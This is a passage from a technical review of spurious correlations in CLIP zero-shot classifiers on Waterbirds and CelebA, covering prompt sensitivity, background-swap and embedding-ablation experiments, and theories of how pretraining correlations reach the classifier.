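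The five models in the *SAGE* experiments allow a small test of whether the prompt procedure changes the order of models. The Spearman correlation between worst-group scores with the plain prompt and with the average of 80 templates is 0.8 on Waterbirds and 0.7 on CelebA. The correlation between scores with the plain prompt and with SAGE is −0.2 on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA. ResNet-50 is second of the five on Waterbirds with the plain prompt and last with SAGE. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but averaging over many templates seems to preserve the order fairly well, while choosing a template for each image does not. A comparison of models should at least use the same prompt procedure for every model.

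### Artefact of wording or real association?

Worst-group accuracy varies widely with the prompt. Published figures for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds run from 10.4% with group prompts to 64.2% with ideal words. These results could suggest that a low score is an artefact of wording. If it is, we would expect the background effect to come and go among sensible prompts in no particular pattern.

The pattern of errors is more stable. In all four of An and colleagues' tests with class-only prompts, the worst group was one where bird and background did not match, and the same was true for Setlur and colleagues. A class offset alone would affect both backgrounds equally. The word "water" in "waterbird" could explain these five results, but it can't explain the drops that remain with species names. It therefore seems likely that at least some CLIP models associate kinds of bird with backgrounds, and that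 the prompts determine how strongly this association affects the answers. The accuracy of over 90% for background prompts is weaker support, because it shows only that the image embedding contains the background, which any good description of a picture should.

For CelebA, the artefact reading is more convincing. With Setlur and colleagues' plain prompt, the main error was labelling people blond who weren't, and adding a phrase to the prompt removed much of that error. Removing gender on the text side changed little. A CLIP model may still use gender when it classifies hair, but these experiments give little sign of it.

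Anyone reporting a worst-group score should therefore give the exact prompts for every class, including any words for the attribute, and the rule for combining several prompts. They should also state whether anyone chose the prompts by looking at labelled images, as Zhang and Ré did when they kept the best of several templates. Choosing prompts this way uses information that a zero-shot classifier isn't supposed to have and biases the score upwards. Methods that learn a correction also need repeated runs. *PRISM* (2025), which learns a projection of the embeddings with guidance from a language model, averages three runs with different random seeds.

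The most useful results to report would be the four group accuracies for each set of prompts, including at least one set that avoids the words "water" and "land". Readers could then tell whether a new prompt reduced the background effect or only moved the threshold. With the published results, they usually have to guess from fractions.

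## Experiments that change the image or the embedding

A CLIP model that misclassifies waterbirds on land may do so because of the land or because of something else about those pictures. Changing only the background, while keeping the bird and the prompts fixed, directly tests whether the background affects the prediction.

### The paired test

In a paired test on Waterbirds, a researcher pastes each bird onto a water photograph and onto a land photograph, classifies both pictures, and counts the birds whose answer differs. Let $r_+$ be the share of birds that the classifier calls "waterbird" only on water, and $r_-$ the share that it calls "waterbird" only on land. Then

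$$\text{reliance}=r_++r_-,\qquad \text{accuracy gap within a class}=r_+-r_-.$$

The accuracy gap between two groups is only a lower bound on how much the model relies on the background. If the model classifies 25% of waterbirds correctly only on water and 7% correctly only on land, the gap is 18 points, but its answer depends on the background for 32% of waterbirds.

The count doesn't use the labels, so wrong labels can't distort it. It also compares each bird with itself, which removes any chance difference between the birds in two groups. It needs a control, because any change to the picture will flip some answers near the threshold. Swapping one forest for another would measure how often that happens.

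Waterbirds suits this test because the cut-and-paste procedure of Sagawa and colleagues can produce as many pairs as a researcher wants. The standard test split, however, contains no pairs. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) divides it into an "Original" half, where bird and background match, and a "Flip" half, where they don't. Each half has 2,897 images, but the two halves show different birds.

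CelebA consists of photographs of real people, so it has no second picture of the same hair on a person of the other gender. An image generator could make one, but it might also change the hair, the make-up or the lighting. Cutting out the face wouldn't remove all the information about gender, because hair length and style also indicate it.

Backgrounds are easier to replace, even in natural photographs. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a pipeline that segments the object, fills the hole it leaves and recombines objects with other backgrounds. It makes two masks with different thresholds to limit how much background stays attached to the object and how much of the object stays in the background. The pipeline produces training images, but the same edits could supply a paired test.

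### Erasing the background

In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) ran something close to a paired test for CLIP. They classified the Waterbirds images with the same prompts before and after erasing everything outside the bird's outline. With all three encoders they tried, erasing the background raised accuracy on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, lowered it on waterbirds on water, and changed it relatively little on landbirds on land.

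Erasing the background lowered accuracy for waterbirds on water, where the background was helpful, and raised it for waterbirds on land, where it was misleading. These opposite changes are good evidence of reliance on the background, because a threshold shift alone would have moved both groups' accuracy in the same direction.

Dai and Joshi conclude that CLIP depends on the background more for waterbirds on water than for landbirds on land. That doesn't follow, because the margins of landbirds on land may be so far from the threshold that removing the background changes few answers.

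*SegDebias* includes a similar experiment with ViT-L/14, in which a segmentation model finds the bird. The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds for five versions of the images.

| Input | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 45.3 | 84.4 |
| Bird only | 56.5 | 88.9 |
| Bird with the background replaced by Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 60.2 |
| Bird repainted onto a random noisy background | 64.3 | 86.2 |
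| Bird on a neutralised background | 71.6 | 88.2 |

Erasing the background so that only the bird remained raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points, but CLIP still misclassified 43.5% of the worst group. Average accuracy was 88.9%, so the worst group must be one of the two waterbird groups. Those two groups should score about the same without backgrounds, which implies that accuracy on landbirds is near 98%. In the margin model, these accuracies correspond to a class offset of about −0.96, and a better threshold would give roughly 87% accuracy in every group. Most of the low score therefore seems to come from a bias towards predicting "landbird".

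The group accuracies in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* support this reading. For a ViT-L/14 with larger input images, they give an offset of −1.00 and a background effect of 0.43. For CLIP's ResNet-50 with the same prompt templates, the offset is 0.06 and the background effect is 0.70. The main problem is therefore the threshold for the ViT-L/14, which has a worst-group accuracy of 34.0%, and the background for the ResNet-50, which has a worst-group accuracy of 44.9%.

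Gaussian noise in the background lowered worst-group accuracy by 11 points and average accuracy by 24, even though noise contains neither water nor forest. An erased or noisy background is unusual and itself affects the model's predictions, so the change in accuracy combines the effect of losing the old background with the effect of the new one. Using real backgrounds of the opposite kind avoids this problem, which is a reason to prefer the paired test.

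The last row of the table shows the full SegDebias method, which alters the background until the background's embedding is equally similar to every class prompt, then puts the bird back. This removes the difference between water and land, but it also removes any offset toward one class that both kinds of background share. The 26-point gain may therefore come partly from removing that offset. On CelebA, where the method neutralises everything except the hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 81.6% and average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.1%. Neutralising the face removes cues to age, skin tone and expression as well as gender, so the gain can't be attributed to removing gender cues alone.

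The case for the method rests partly on an experiment with 1,500 images. After the bird or the hair was removed, the margin of what was left correlated positively with the margin of the full image on both benchmarks. On the balanced Waterbirds test split, this is fair evidence that backgrounds affect the answer, though the shape of the hole may still reveal the type of bird. On CelebA it is weak evidence, because faces and hair are correlated in real people. A classifier that used only hair could produce the same correlation if blond people tended to have faces that CLIP also associates with blond hair.

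### Other differences between the groups

Some Places photographs already contain birds. If a sparrow is pasted onto a lake scene with ducks in it, "waterbird" is a reasonable answer, but the benchmark counts it as an error. A paired test would count it as reliance on the background, although CLIP may be responding to the ducks rather than the lake. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* addresses this by discarding such photographs and rebuilding the images. On the rebuilt images, a ViT-B/16 CLIP pretrained on LAION data still got only 50.7% of its worst group right. Zaazou and Thomas reported 51.3% for the same type of model, apparently on the usual images. Extra birds therefore probably don't explain much of the low score, though the two tests may differ in other ways.

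Wrong species labels lower accuracy too. The waterbird list in *Just Train Twice* (2021) includes "tern", which also appears within "Western meadowlark" and "Eastern towhee". A script that searched species names for those letters alone would label these landbirds as waterbirds, so anyone generating new images should check for this. Such errors can lower accuracy on all waterbirds, but they can't easily create a gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, because the benchmark assigns test backgrounds without regard to species within a class.

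Pasting a bird onto a new background leaves hard edges, mismatched lighting and a thin rim of the original scene. A rim of sea around a gull will be less visible against an ocean than against bamboo. Erasing the background doesn't remove the rim, but using several land and several water backgrounds would show whether the background's effect depends on how well the bird blends in.

CelebA's label errors are better documented. In *MAAD-Face* (2020), human evaluators judged 85% of CelebA's annotations correct across its 40 attributes. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports error rates that vary widely by attribute. For grey hair, the rate was 3.78% among negative values and 17.00% among positive ones, perhaps because the definition is ambiguous. None of these figures is specific to blond hair, but pale blond and grey hair are easy to confuse.

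Even rare labelling errors could matter for blond men, because the group is so small. Suppose annotators wrongly marked one in 200 people without blond hair as blond, regardless of gender. In the test split this would affect about 38 men and 49 women. Those men would be 21% of the 180 images labelled as blond men, while the women would be 2% of the 2,480 labelled as blond women. A classifier that identified hair colour perfectly and ignored gender would score 79% on blond men and 98% on blond women, a 19-point gap that would look like reliance on gender.

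Natural photographs can also differ between groups in ways that no label records. CounterAnimal, a benchmark made to challenge CLIP, sorts animal photographs into those with common backgrounds and those with unusual ones. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), the accuracy gap between the two sets remains after cropping to the animal and replacing the background with grey. Some of the gap must therefore come from the animals or how they appear, perhaps their pose or how much of them is visible. The same could be true of blond men and blond women in CelebA.

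### Removing the background from the embedding

Researchers can also leave the picture alone and edit the vector that CLIP makes from it. This works best if the embedding is close to a sum of an object part and a background part. Zaazou and Thomas tested this with 300,000 composites of random objects on random scenes. They embedded the object alone ($v_a$), the scene alone ($v_b$) and the composite ($v_{a,b}$), and computed

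$$S=\frac{v_{a,b}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_{a,b}\rVert\,\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}.$$

The average $S$ was 0.79 to 0.82 for CLIP and about 0.9 for SigLIP 2. Encoders trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.63 to 0.75, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, scored about 0.65.

These values need a baseline because CLIP's image embeddings all lie in a fairly narrow cone. If any two images had a cosine similarity of 0.5, three unrelated images would give $S=0.58$, and at 0.7 they would give 0.76. Still, if the embedding were approximately a sum, the paired test would be easy to interpret, because the background would add about the same amount to every bird's margin and the answer would flip only for birds whose own margin was close to the threshold.

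*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) applies a related idea by combining images with the embeddings of other scenes, such as marshes and orchards, without making new pictures. This takes less work than pasting, but it would be a less convincing test of reliance because it assumes that the embedding of a real composite would behave like the constructed one.

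The clearest embedding-level evidence comes from the ablation study in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. A vision transformer's final embedding is a sum of contributions from its attention heads and other layers. The researchers scored each of these components by how closely it tracked differences in location, using words such as "sea", "forest" and "marsh". They picked the ten most tied to location but not to birds, and replaced each one's contribution with its average over the dataset. This required no group labels.

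| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| Waterbird on land | 50.7 | 74.6 |
| Landbird on water | 53.4 | 74.4 |
| Landbird on land | 94.8 | 85.7 |
| Pull of the bird (α) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Pull of the background (β) | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Class offset (b) | −0.07 | −0.04 |

The last three rows apply the margin model's formulas to the published accuracies. The ablation removed most of the background's effect and left the bird's effect almost unchanged. Before the ablation, the offset was close to zero, so changing the threshold could not have raised worst-group accuracy above about 52%. For this encoder, the low score comes mainly from the background.

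Replacing each contribution with its average rather than with zero matters because it leaves the average embedding unchanged, so the ablation can't easily raise the score just by shifting the threshold. A control that ablated ten components unrelated to location would further strengthen the result.

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) decomposed the image embeddings of a ViT-B/32 CLIP into 50 directions, or "concepts", and matched each one with text descriptions. If a concept's best-matching descriptions named different birds but the same background, they treated it as a background concept and removed it by setting its coefficient to zero. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts gave 39.0%, so the decomposition alone didn't produce the gain.

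The result is weaker evidence of reliance than it appears. Setting a coefficient to zero removes its average as well as its variation, which can move the threshold. The group sizes suggest that this happened. The paper's dataset table lists 4,795 Waterbirds images, the size of the training split, although for CelebA it lists the test split. In the Waterbirds training split, no whole number of the 56 waterbirds on land or the 184 landbirds on water gives 38.1%, but 403 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water does. Given the average accuracy of 84.8%, CLIP must have classified at least about 98% of the landbirds correctly.

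If Zhao and colleagues used those images, the background matched the bird in their worst group, and CLIP's main problem was that it predicted "landbird" far too often. Removing a helpful background should then have lowered that group's accuracy, so a better threshold would be a more natural explanation for the gain. The figures would also fit a worst group of landbirds on water in the test split, with 859 of 2,255 classified correctly, provided the average used training-split weights. In that case, the gain would support the claim that CLIP relies on the background. Publishing all four group accuracies would show which group was worst.

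In the same paper's CelebA experiment, Zhao and colleagues chose eyeglasses as the spurious attribute, so the results provide no evidence about gender. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%.

### Information that is present and information that is used

CLIP recognises the spurious attribute very well when the prompts describe it. Setlur and colleagues used the prompts "Bird in front of water." and "Bird in front of a forest." on Waterbirds, and also tested attribute prompts on CelebA. They also fitted two linear classifiers to the same frozen image features, a standard one and one trained by group DRO with the true group labels.

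| Classifier | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, predicting the attribute | 90.55 | 95.01 |
| Zero-shot, predicting the label | 59.38 | 77.69 |
| Linear, standard training, predicting the label | 70.71 | 54.84 |
| Linear, group DRO, predicting the label | 93.23 | 90.79 |

A zero-shot classifier compares the embedding with only one direction, the difference between its two prompts, and ignores everything at right angles to it. It can therefore ignore an attribute that is readable from the embedding, so the top row does not show that CLIP uses the attribute when it predicts the label. Suppose an embedding had two coordinates, one for the bird and one for the background. The background would be readable from the embedding whatever the classifier's weights, but a classifier with weights (1, 0) would ignore it and one with weights (1, 1) would use it.

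The two linear classifiers show the same thing with real data. Both used CLIP's image features on CelebA, but one got 54.8% of its worst group right and the other 90.8%. The embeddings must therefore contain enough information to identify hair colour in every group, and how well a classifier uses it depends on its weights and threshold.

Dai and Joshi found similar results for 29 CelebA attributes that are unevenly distributed between men and women. They fitted a linear layer to ViT-L/14 features, giving the rarer groups extra weight, and worst-group accuracy exceeded 75% for more than 25 of the attributes.

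Group DRO's large advantage over zero-shot classification has several possible sources. The linear classifier learns a new direction, which may avoid the background. It also learns a threshold and, from examples, how the benchmark defines its classes, including that a kingfisher counts as a landbird. The 34-point gain on Waterbirds therefore doesn't measure how much the zero-shot classifier relied on the background.

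A classifier can't use information that the embedding lacks. Zaazou and Thomas retrained CLIP's image encoder so that pictures of the same object on different backgrounds had nearly the same embedding, which left little information about the background. A linear probe then classified more than 90% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly, even though every bird in its training split was on a matching background.

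Another experiment by Dai and Joshi bears more directly on whether zero-shot classification uses the background, because it looks at the prompt embeddings. They collected 800 to 1,000 photographs for each of several animals and scenes, and checked that the scenes didn't contain the animals. The prompt "a photo of a camel" was strongly associated with deserts, and "a photo of a cow" with pastures. They saw no comparable difference between forests and deserts for dogs. Unlike "waterbird", the word "camel" doesn't contain the name of its usual setting, so the wording of the class name can't explain this association. If a prompt's embedding resembles those of the usual background, that background will shift the margin somewhat, though the similarities alone don't show how many answers it changes.

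### Heat maps and embedding plots

Papers on CLIP often illustrate what a classifier relies on with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to colour the parts of an image that contribute most to a class score. The resulting heat map can suggest which parts of the image to investigate, but it doesn't show what the classifier would have answered with a different background. Readers still tend to conclude that the classifier used the lake if the colour falls on the lake rather than the duck. The introduction to *SegDebias* goes further and states that misplaced attention directly causes the accuracy gaps between groups.

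Heat maps and accuracy can also give conflicting results. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* measures how well the Grad-CAM map for the correct class fits a box around the bird, relative to the map for the other class. A score of 1 is best, and 0.5 means both maps fit equally well.

| Encoder and training | Worst-group accuracy | Map score for the worst group |
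|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, zero-shot | 44.9 | 0.479 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned with CLIP's loss | 77.1 | 0.128 |
| ViT-L/14, standard training | 58.1 | 0.680 |
| ViT-L/14, group DRO | 90.8 | 0.644 |

Fine-tuning the ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy by 32 points while the map score fell by almost three quarters. With ViT-L/14, group DRO was 33 points more accurate than standard training on the worst group but had a slightly lower map score. The paper takes the background in the group DRO maps as a sign that the spurious correlation persists. The maps may instead be a poor indicator of what determines the model's answer.

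Earlier work on trained classifiers supports the same conclusion. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, the quality of the heat maps explained only 8% of the variation in accuracy on mismatched Waterbirds images. The method with the best maps had the worst accuracy on those images.

*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) combines Grad-CAM with t-SNE and UMAP, two methods for drawing embeddings as points on a plane. In its plots of Waterbirds, CLIP's embeddings separate more clearly by background than by type of bird, which the paper presents as confirmation of a spurious correlation. But the background fills most of each picture, so it would be expected to dominate such a plot even if it had no effect on how well the image matched each prompt. The paper also reports that retraining only CLIP's last layer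 greatly improves worst-group accuracy, so the embeddings do distinguish the types of bird along some direction that the plots don't show clearly.

### Reliance without a history

The erasure and ablation results are good evidence that some CLIP encoders rely on the background with some prompts. A paired test could measure that reliance as a percentage. But the percentage would be the same whether CLIP had learned from captions to associate ducks with lakes, had matched the word "water" in "waterbird" to the scene, or had given most weight to whatever fills most of the image.

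The ablation study gives a reason to take the last possibility seriously. Removing location components raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for DINO as well as for CLIP, with DINO's rising from 80.0% to 91.1%. DINO's encoder learned from ImageNet pictures without captions, so correlations between words and backgrounds can't have shaped it.

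## Theories of how a pretraining correlation reaches the classifier

DINO's result shows that a model can use backgrounds without having seen a caption. Several teams have studied mathematically whether a CLIP-style model will learn to use the background if certain words and backgrounds occur together in its pretraining data. In two of the resulting theorems, accuracy falls below chance when the background conflicts with the label. According to a third analysis, detailed captions can prevent this.

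### One caption, one feature

Setlur and colleagues reduce each image to a few numbers. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the attribute $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The image contains

$$x_r\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2),\qquad x_a=a,$$

along with pure noise. In terms of Waterbirds, $x_r$ is a noisy view of the bird and $x_a$ is a perfectly clear view of the background. The model has only four captions, which amount to "waterbird", "landbird", "water" and "land". Each caption names the bird or the background but never both, and an image with the caption "waterbird" is a random draw from all waterbird images.

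The image encoder $\phi$ and the text encoder $\omega$ are linear and minimise a spectral contrastive loss, a simpler relative of CLIP's loss:

$$-2\,\mathbb E_{(x,t)}\big[\phi(x)\cdot\omega(t)\big]+\mathbb E_x\mathbb E_t\big[(\phi(x)\cdot\omega(t))^2\big].$$

The first term rewards similarity between an image $x$ and its own caption $t$. The second penalises large similarities, positive or negative, between randomly paired images and captions.

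With $p=0.95$, the captions "waterbird" and "water" describe nearly the same set of images. Separating these two captions from "landbird" and "land" therefore lowers the training loss most, while separating "waterbird" from "water" lowers it little. In the solution that Setlur and colleagues derive, "waterbird" and "water" have identical embeddings, and so do "landbird" and "land". The zero-shot classifier for the bird is then the same function as the one for the background, so one of their two predictions must be wrong when bird and background conflict.

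Because the image encoder represents the background clearly and the bird noisily, the shared function gives the background more weight. The label classifier then does worse than chance on images whose bird and background don't match, while the attribute classifier does well. Setlur and colleagues prove this for unlimited pretraining data and offer it as an explanation of why larger datasets did not close the gap in their experiments. But the proof assumes that the correlation stays the same as data is added, and a larger web dataset may have a different one.

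### A numerical case

The appendix gives formulas for the size of the effect, but they need three corrections. Write $r=2p-1$ for the correlation between label and attribute. The shared classifier answers $+1$ when

$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\,x_r+\cos\theta\,x_a>0,\qquad \tan2\theta=\frac{4\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}{\sigma^2\,(r+1/r)}.$$

This expression for $\theta$ follows from the appendix's own matrices. The printed one lacks the square root. The printed error formula also has the wrong sign on one term, and the formula for the attribute classifier's error gives a negative number. With the corrections, label accuracy on the mismatched groups is

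$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\,\cot\theta}{\sigma}\right).$$

For $p=0.95$ and $\sigma=1$, $\theta$ is 35.2 degrees, and the background has about twice the weight of the bird. The classifier gets the bird right in 15.8% of mismatched images and the background right in the other 84.2%. It gets both right in 99.9% of matching images. The label result is therefore as bad as the theorem claims, but the attribute classifier isn't nearly perfect on every group. If the sign error were left in, the label classifier would be wrong on 99.9% of mismatched images instead of 84.2%.

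A bigger problem appears when $p$ varies. Setlur and colleagues state that the label classifier gets worse as the correlation rises, but their formulas imply the opposite. This happens because one of the two coordinates of their text embedding has the same value for all four captions, so it cannot help match images with captions. Minimising the loss directly gives an embedding that uses that coordinate to separate "waterbird" from "water". The label classifier then gives weight $1-r^2$ to the bird and $r\sigma^2$ to the background, and the attribute classifier uses only the background. The table gives accuracy on mismatched images for $\sigma=1$.

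| Agreement between label and attribute, $p$ | Label, appendix solution | Attribute, appendix solution | Label, direct minimum | Attribute, direct minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | under 0.1 | over 99.9 | 81.6 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 12.1 | 87.9 | 63.1 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 15.8 | 84.2 | under 0.1 | 100 |

The direct minimum supports the main claim, and its behavior is more sensible because a stronger correlation now does more harm. Label accuracy falls below chance once $p$ exceeds about 0.81. But the two classifiers are no longer the same, so identical text embeddings do not cause the failure. In this model, contrastive pretraining has the same weakness as standard training, because the label weights are those that least-squares regression on the labels would give.

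The measured scores are also evidence against identical embeddings. CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 59.4% for the bird and 90.6% for the background, so it must have classified both correctly in at least 49.9% of the images in every mismatched group. If the bird and background classifiers were the same function, that share would be zero.

### How large and how reliable the attribute is

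Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, prove a similar result with a different loss. The bird feature is again $x_r\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2)$, but the background feature now has a size $h$ and some noise of its own, $x_a\sim\mathcal N(ha,\tau^2)$. The captions contain both features in full. The encoders are linear, and for $n$ pairs with similarities $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$, they minimise

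$$\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\big[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert W_I^{\top}W_T\rVert_F^2,$$

where $W_I$ and $W_T$ are the encoders' weights and $\rho$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. This linearised loss has a simple solution. The similarity between an image and a text is approximately a sum of products of their features, and each product's weight is the covariance of those two features across the pretraining pairs. If waterbird captions tend to accompany water backgrounds, water in a picture raises its similarity to a waterbird prompt.

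The theorem needs several conditions. The label and attribute must agree almost always, with $p$ approaching 1 as the dataset grows. The background must be less noisy than the bird, and the inputs must have at least about as many dimensions as there are training pairs. The background must also be large enough, with

$$h\ge\frac{\sigma^2+2}{2},$$

while the bird feature has size 1. Wang and colleagues then show that the error on mismatched images is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, up to a term that vanishes as the dataset grows, where

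$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma^2+2-2hp}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2hp-1)^2\tau^2}}.$$

Under the size condition, $\kappa$ is at or below zero when $p$ reaches 1, so the error is at least 50%. With $\sigma=1$, the background has to be at least 1.5 times the size of the bird feature.

The proof contains two slips. It uses $2hp-1$ for the covariance between label and background, although the definitions give $h(2p-1)$, and it gives the background in mismatched test images an average size of 1 instead of $h$. With both corrected, accuracy falls below chance when

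$$h^2(2p-1)>1+\sigma^2.$$

The theorem's conclusion still holds, because a background that meets the published size condition also meets the corrected one when $p$ is close enough to 1. Size and reliability trade off in the corrected inequality. With $\sigma=1$, a background feature of size 2 does this much damage once $p$ exceeds 0.75, but one of size 1 does not, even at $p=1$.

Wang and colleagues interpret a large $h$ as a background that fills much of the image. Waterbirds backgrounds do, but $h$ is the strength of a feature relative to the bird feature, not its area in pixels, and nobody has measured $h$ for CLIP.

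### How detailed captions can help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, earlier analysed the same loss and the same kind of data, but with a background feature of size 1. For $\sigma=1$ and a nearly perfect correlation, they found that the contrastive model gets 69% of mismatched images right. By a theorem they take from earlier work, a supervised classifier trained on the same data gets at most a third right. The contrastive model's overall accuracy is at least 81% when backgrounds are random, and no classifier can exceed 85% because the bird feature is noisy.

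Xue and colleagues attribute the advantage to contrastive training's need to distinguish images within the same class. A supervised classifier only has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so it can easily rely on a clear background instead of the birds, which vary in appearance. Contrastive training also pushes a picture of a white gull away from the caption of a grey heron, although both are waterbirds. The model therefore has to learn how waterbirds differ from one another, which increases the weight it places on the bird.

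This works only if the captions describe those differences. Suppose they do so with probability $\pi$ and otherwise give only the type of bird. With a prompt that names the bird and implies nothing about the background, the margin is proportional to

$$(1+\pi\sigma^2)\,x_r+h(2p-1)\,x_a.$$

Xue and colleagues print $\pi^2$ in their accuracy formula, but their definition of the captions gives $\pi$. The two are equal when $\pi$ is 0 or 1. Extra detail about the background makes almost no difference, because it doesn't change the covariance between background and label. The next table shows accuracy on mismatched images, calculated from this formula with $p=0.95$, $\sigma=1$ and negligible noise in the background.

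| Size of the background feature, $h$ | Captions describe each bird | Captions give only the type of bird |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.9 | 54.0 |
| 1.5 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.5 |

The theorems of Wang and colleagues and Xue and colleagues are compatible because they cover different cases. Contrastive training on detailed captions is robust to a modest background feature but not to a large one.

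Xue and colleagues also describe how images of other classes can help a model overcome a large spurious feature. Most pictures of trees may show green leaves, but a picture of a wolf may have a bare tree behind it. If the caption mentions the tree, the model learns that trees needn't be green. A supervised classifier gets only the label "wolf", so it learns nothing about trees from this picture.

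Their second model has $m$ pairs of classes. Each pair has its own core feature of size 1 and its own spurious feature of size $h$, and in pretraining the spurious feature always matches the class. In images of other classes, the same two features appear independently of each other at a fraction $w$ of their usual strength. Zero-shot accuracy is 100% if

$$w^2m>\frac{h^2(1+w)}{1-w}-1+w^2.$$

For a spurious feature ten times as large as the core feature and $w=1/3$, supervised accuracy is at most 60%. The contrastive model needs $m$ to be at least 1,793, which means 3,586 classes, to reach 100%. Captions also have to mention these secondary features often enough. With 20,000 classes, the required rate is about 18%, and below it accuracy is at most 50%. This protection is plausible for CLIP because web captions cover a huge range of subjects, but how often they mention a duck in a picture of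 something else has to be measured.

Xue and colleagues tested the role of caption detail with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour matched the class in 99.5% of training images. Contrastive training was more robust than supervised training when the simulated captions gave the exact digit, but lost much of that robustness when they gave only the class. Naming the exact shade of the background had little effect.

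Wang and colleagues found that contrastive training performed about as well as supervised training in a similar digit experiment with perfectly encoded captions. They found the same in a fine-tuning test on ColoredCOCO, a set of objects on coloured backgrounds. The captions in the digit experiment named the digit and the colour, but each digit was its own class, so the captions didn't describe any variation within a class. Xue and colleagues would expect little benefit from contrastive training under that condition, so the digit result is compatible with their experiment.

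### The assumptions that separate the results

Setlur et al. and Xue et al. can reach opposite conclusions from the same images. For $p=0.95$, $\sigma=1$ and a clean background feature of size 1, accuracy on mismatched images depends on the loss and the captions.

| Loss | Captions | Accuracy on mismatched images |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral, appendix solution | Name the bird type or the background | 15.8 |
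| Spectral, direct minimum | Name the bird type or the background | under 0.1 |
| Linearised | Name the bird type or the background | 54.0 |
| Linearised | Describe both in full | 70.9 |

Changing the loss matters more here than changing the captions. The spectral loss penalises large similarities between random pairs, so noise in a feature raises the loss and the feature gets less weight. The linearised loss penalises only the encoders' weights, so noise in the bird feature adds no penalty, and if the captions describe that noise, it increases the feature's weight. The variability of birds therefore harms the classifier in one theory and helps it in the other. CLIP uses a different loss from both, and the encoders in all three analyses are linear, so the theorems can't show which effect is stronger in CLIP.

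Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, change another assumption by having an image fully determine everything its caption correctly describes. They prove that an ideal contrastive model then ignores any feature that captions omit or randomly alter, even one correlated with the features they correctly describe. If captions named birds and never mentioned water, the model would discard the background. A correlated background helps a model only when the bird itself is hard to read, as the other theories assume.

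Cai and colleagues prove this for continuous features and for the best possible solution to a simplified loss, which may differ from the solution to CLIP's actual loss. Their result is still a reason not to assume that every correlation in web images reaches the classifier. It is also consistent with CLIP recognising backgrounds well, since many captions mention them.

### From a low score back to its cause

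All of these theorems assume a correlation in the pretraining data, and the theorem in *SAGE* assumes a bias in the model. Researchers with a low Waterbirds score have to reason backward from the score to its cause. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) does this when it states that zero-shot CLIP models associate attributes with classes because of imbalanced training data.

Setlur and colleagues make the particularly strong assumption that the pretraining data consist entirely of images like those in the benchmark, with the same correlation. There is no reason to expect the 95% figure from Waterbirds to hold on the web. If the true figure were 70%, the direct minimum of the same model would give 70% accuracy on mismatched images, well above chance. The theorem can therefore be used to predict a low score only if the correlation in the pretraining data is already known.

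The theorems also leave out other causes of error. These models all treat both classes alike, so none can produce a class offset. *From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP models for unexpected associations on ImageNet and found more than 220 failure cases of four kinds: spurious visual correlations, ambiguous words such as "crane", compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", and text in the picture. "Waterbird" is also a compound noun. CLIP resisted spurious correlations better than linear classifiers did, but handled ambiguous words and text in images much worse. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) also warns that a drop in accuracy need not mean reliance on the background.

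In the model of Xue and colleagues, a classifier can also rely on the background to exactly the same degree whether it learned a shortcut in pretraining or the reliance comes only from the prompt's wording. Take $\sigma=1$ and a clean background feature of size 1. If label and background always agree in pretraining and the prompt is neutral about the background, the classifier learns the shortcut and its margin is proportional to $2x_r+x_a$. The margin is also proportional to $2x_r+x_a$ if label and background are unrelated in pretraining but the word "waterbird" suggests water as strongly as it suggests the bird. The two classifiers give the same answer to every image, and both score 93.3% on matching images and 69.1% on mismatched ones.

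Bayes' rule shows how much a low score can support the claim of a pretraining shortcut. For possible causes $C_i$ and a low score $L$,

$$P(C_i\mid L)=\frac{P(L\mid C_i)\,P(C_i)}{\sum_jP(L\mid C_j)\,P(C_j)}.$$

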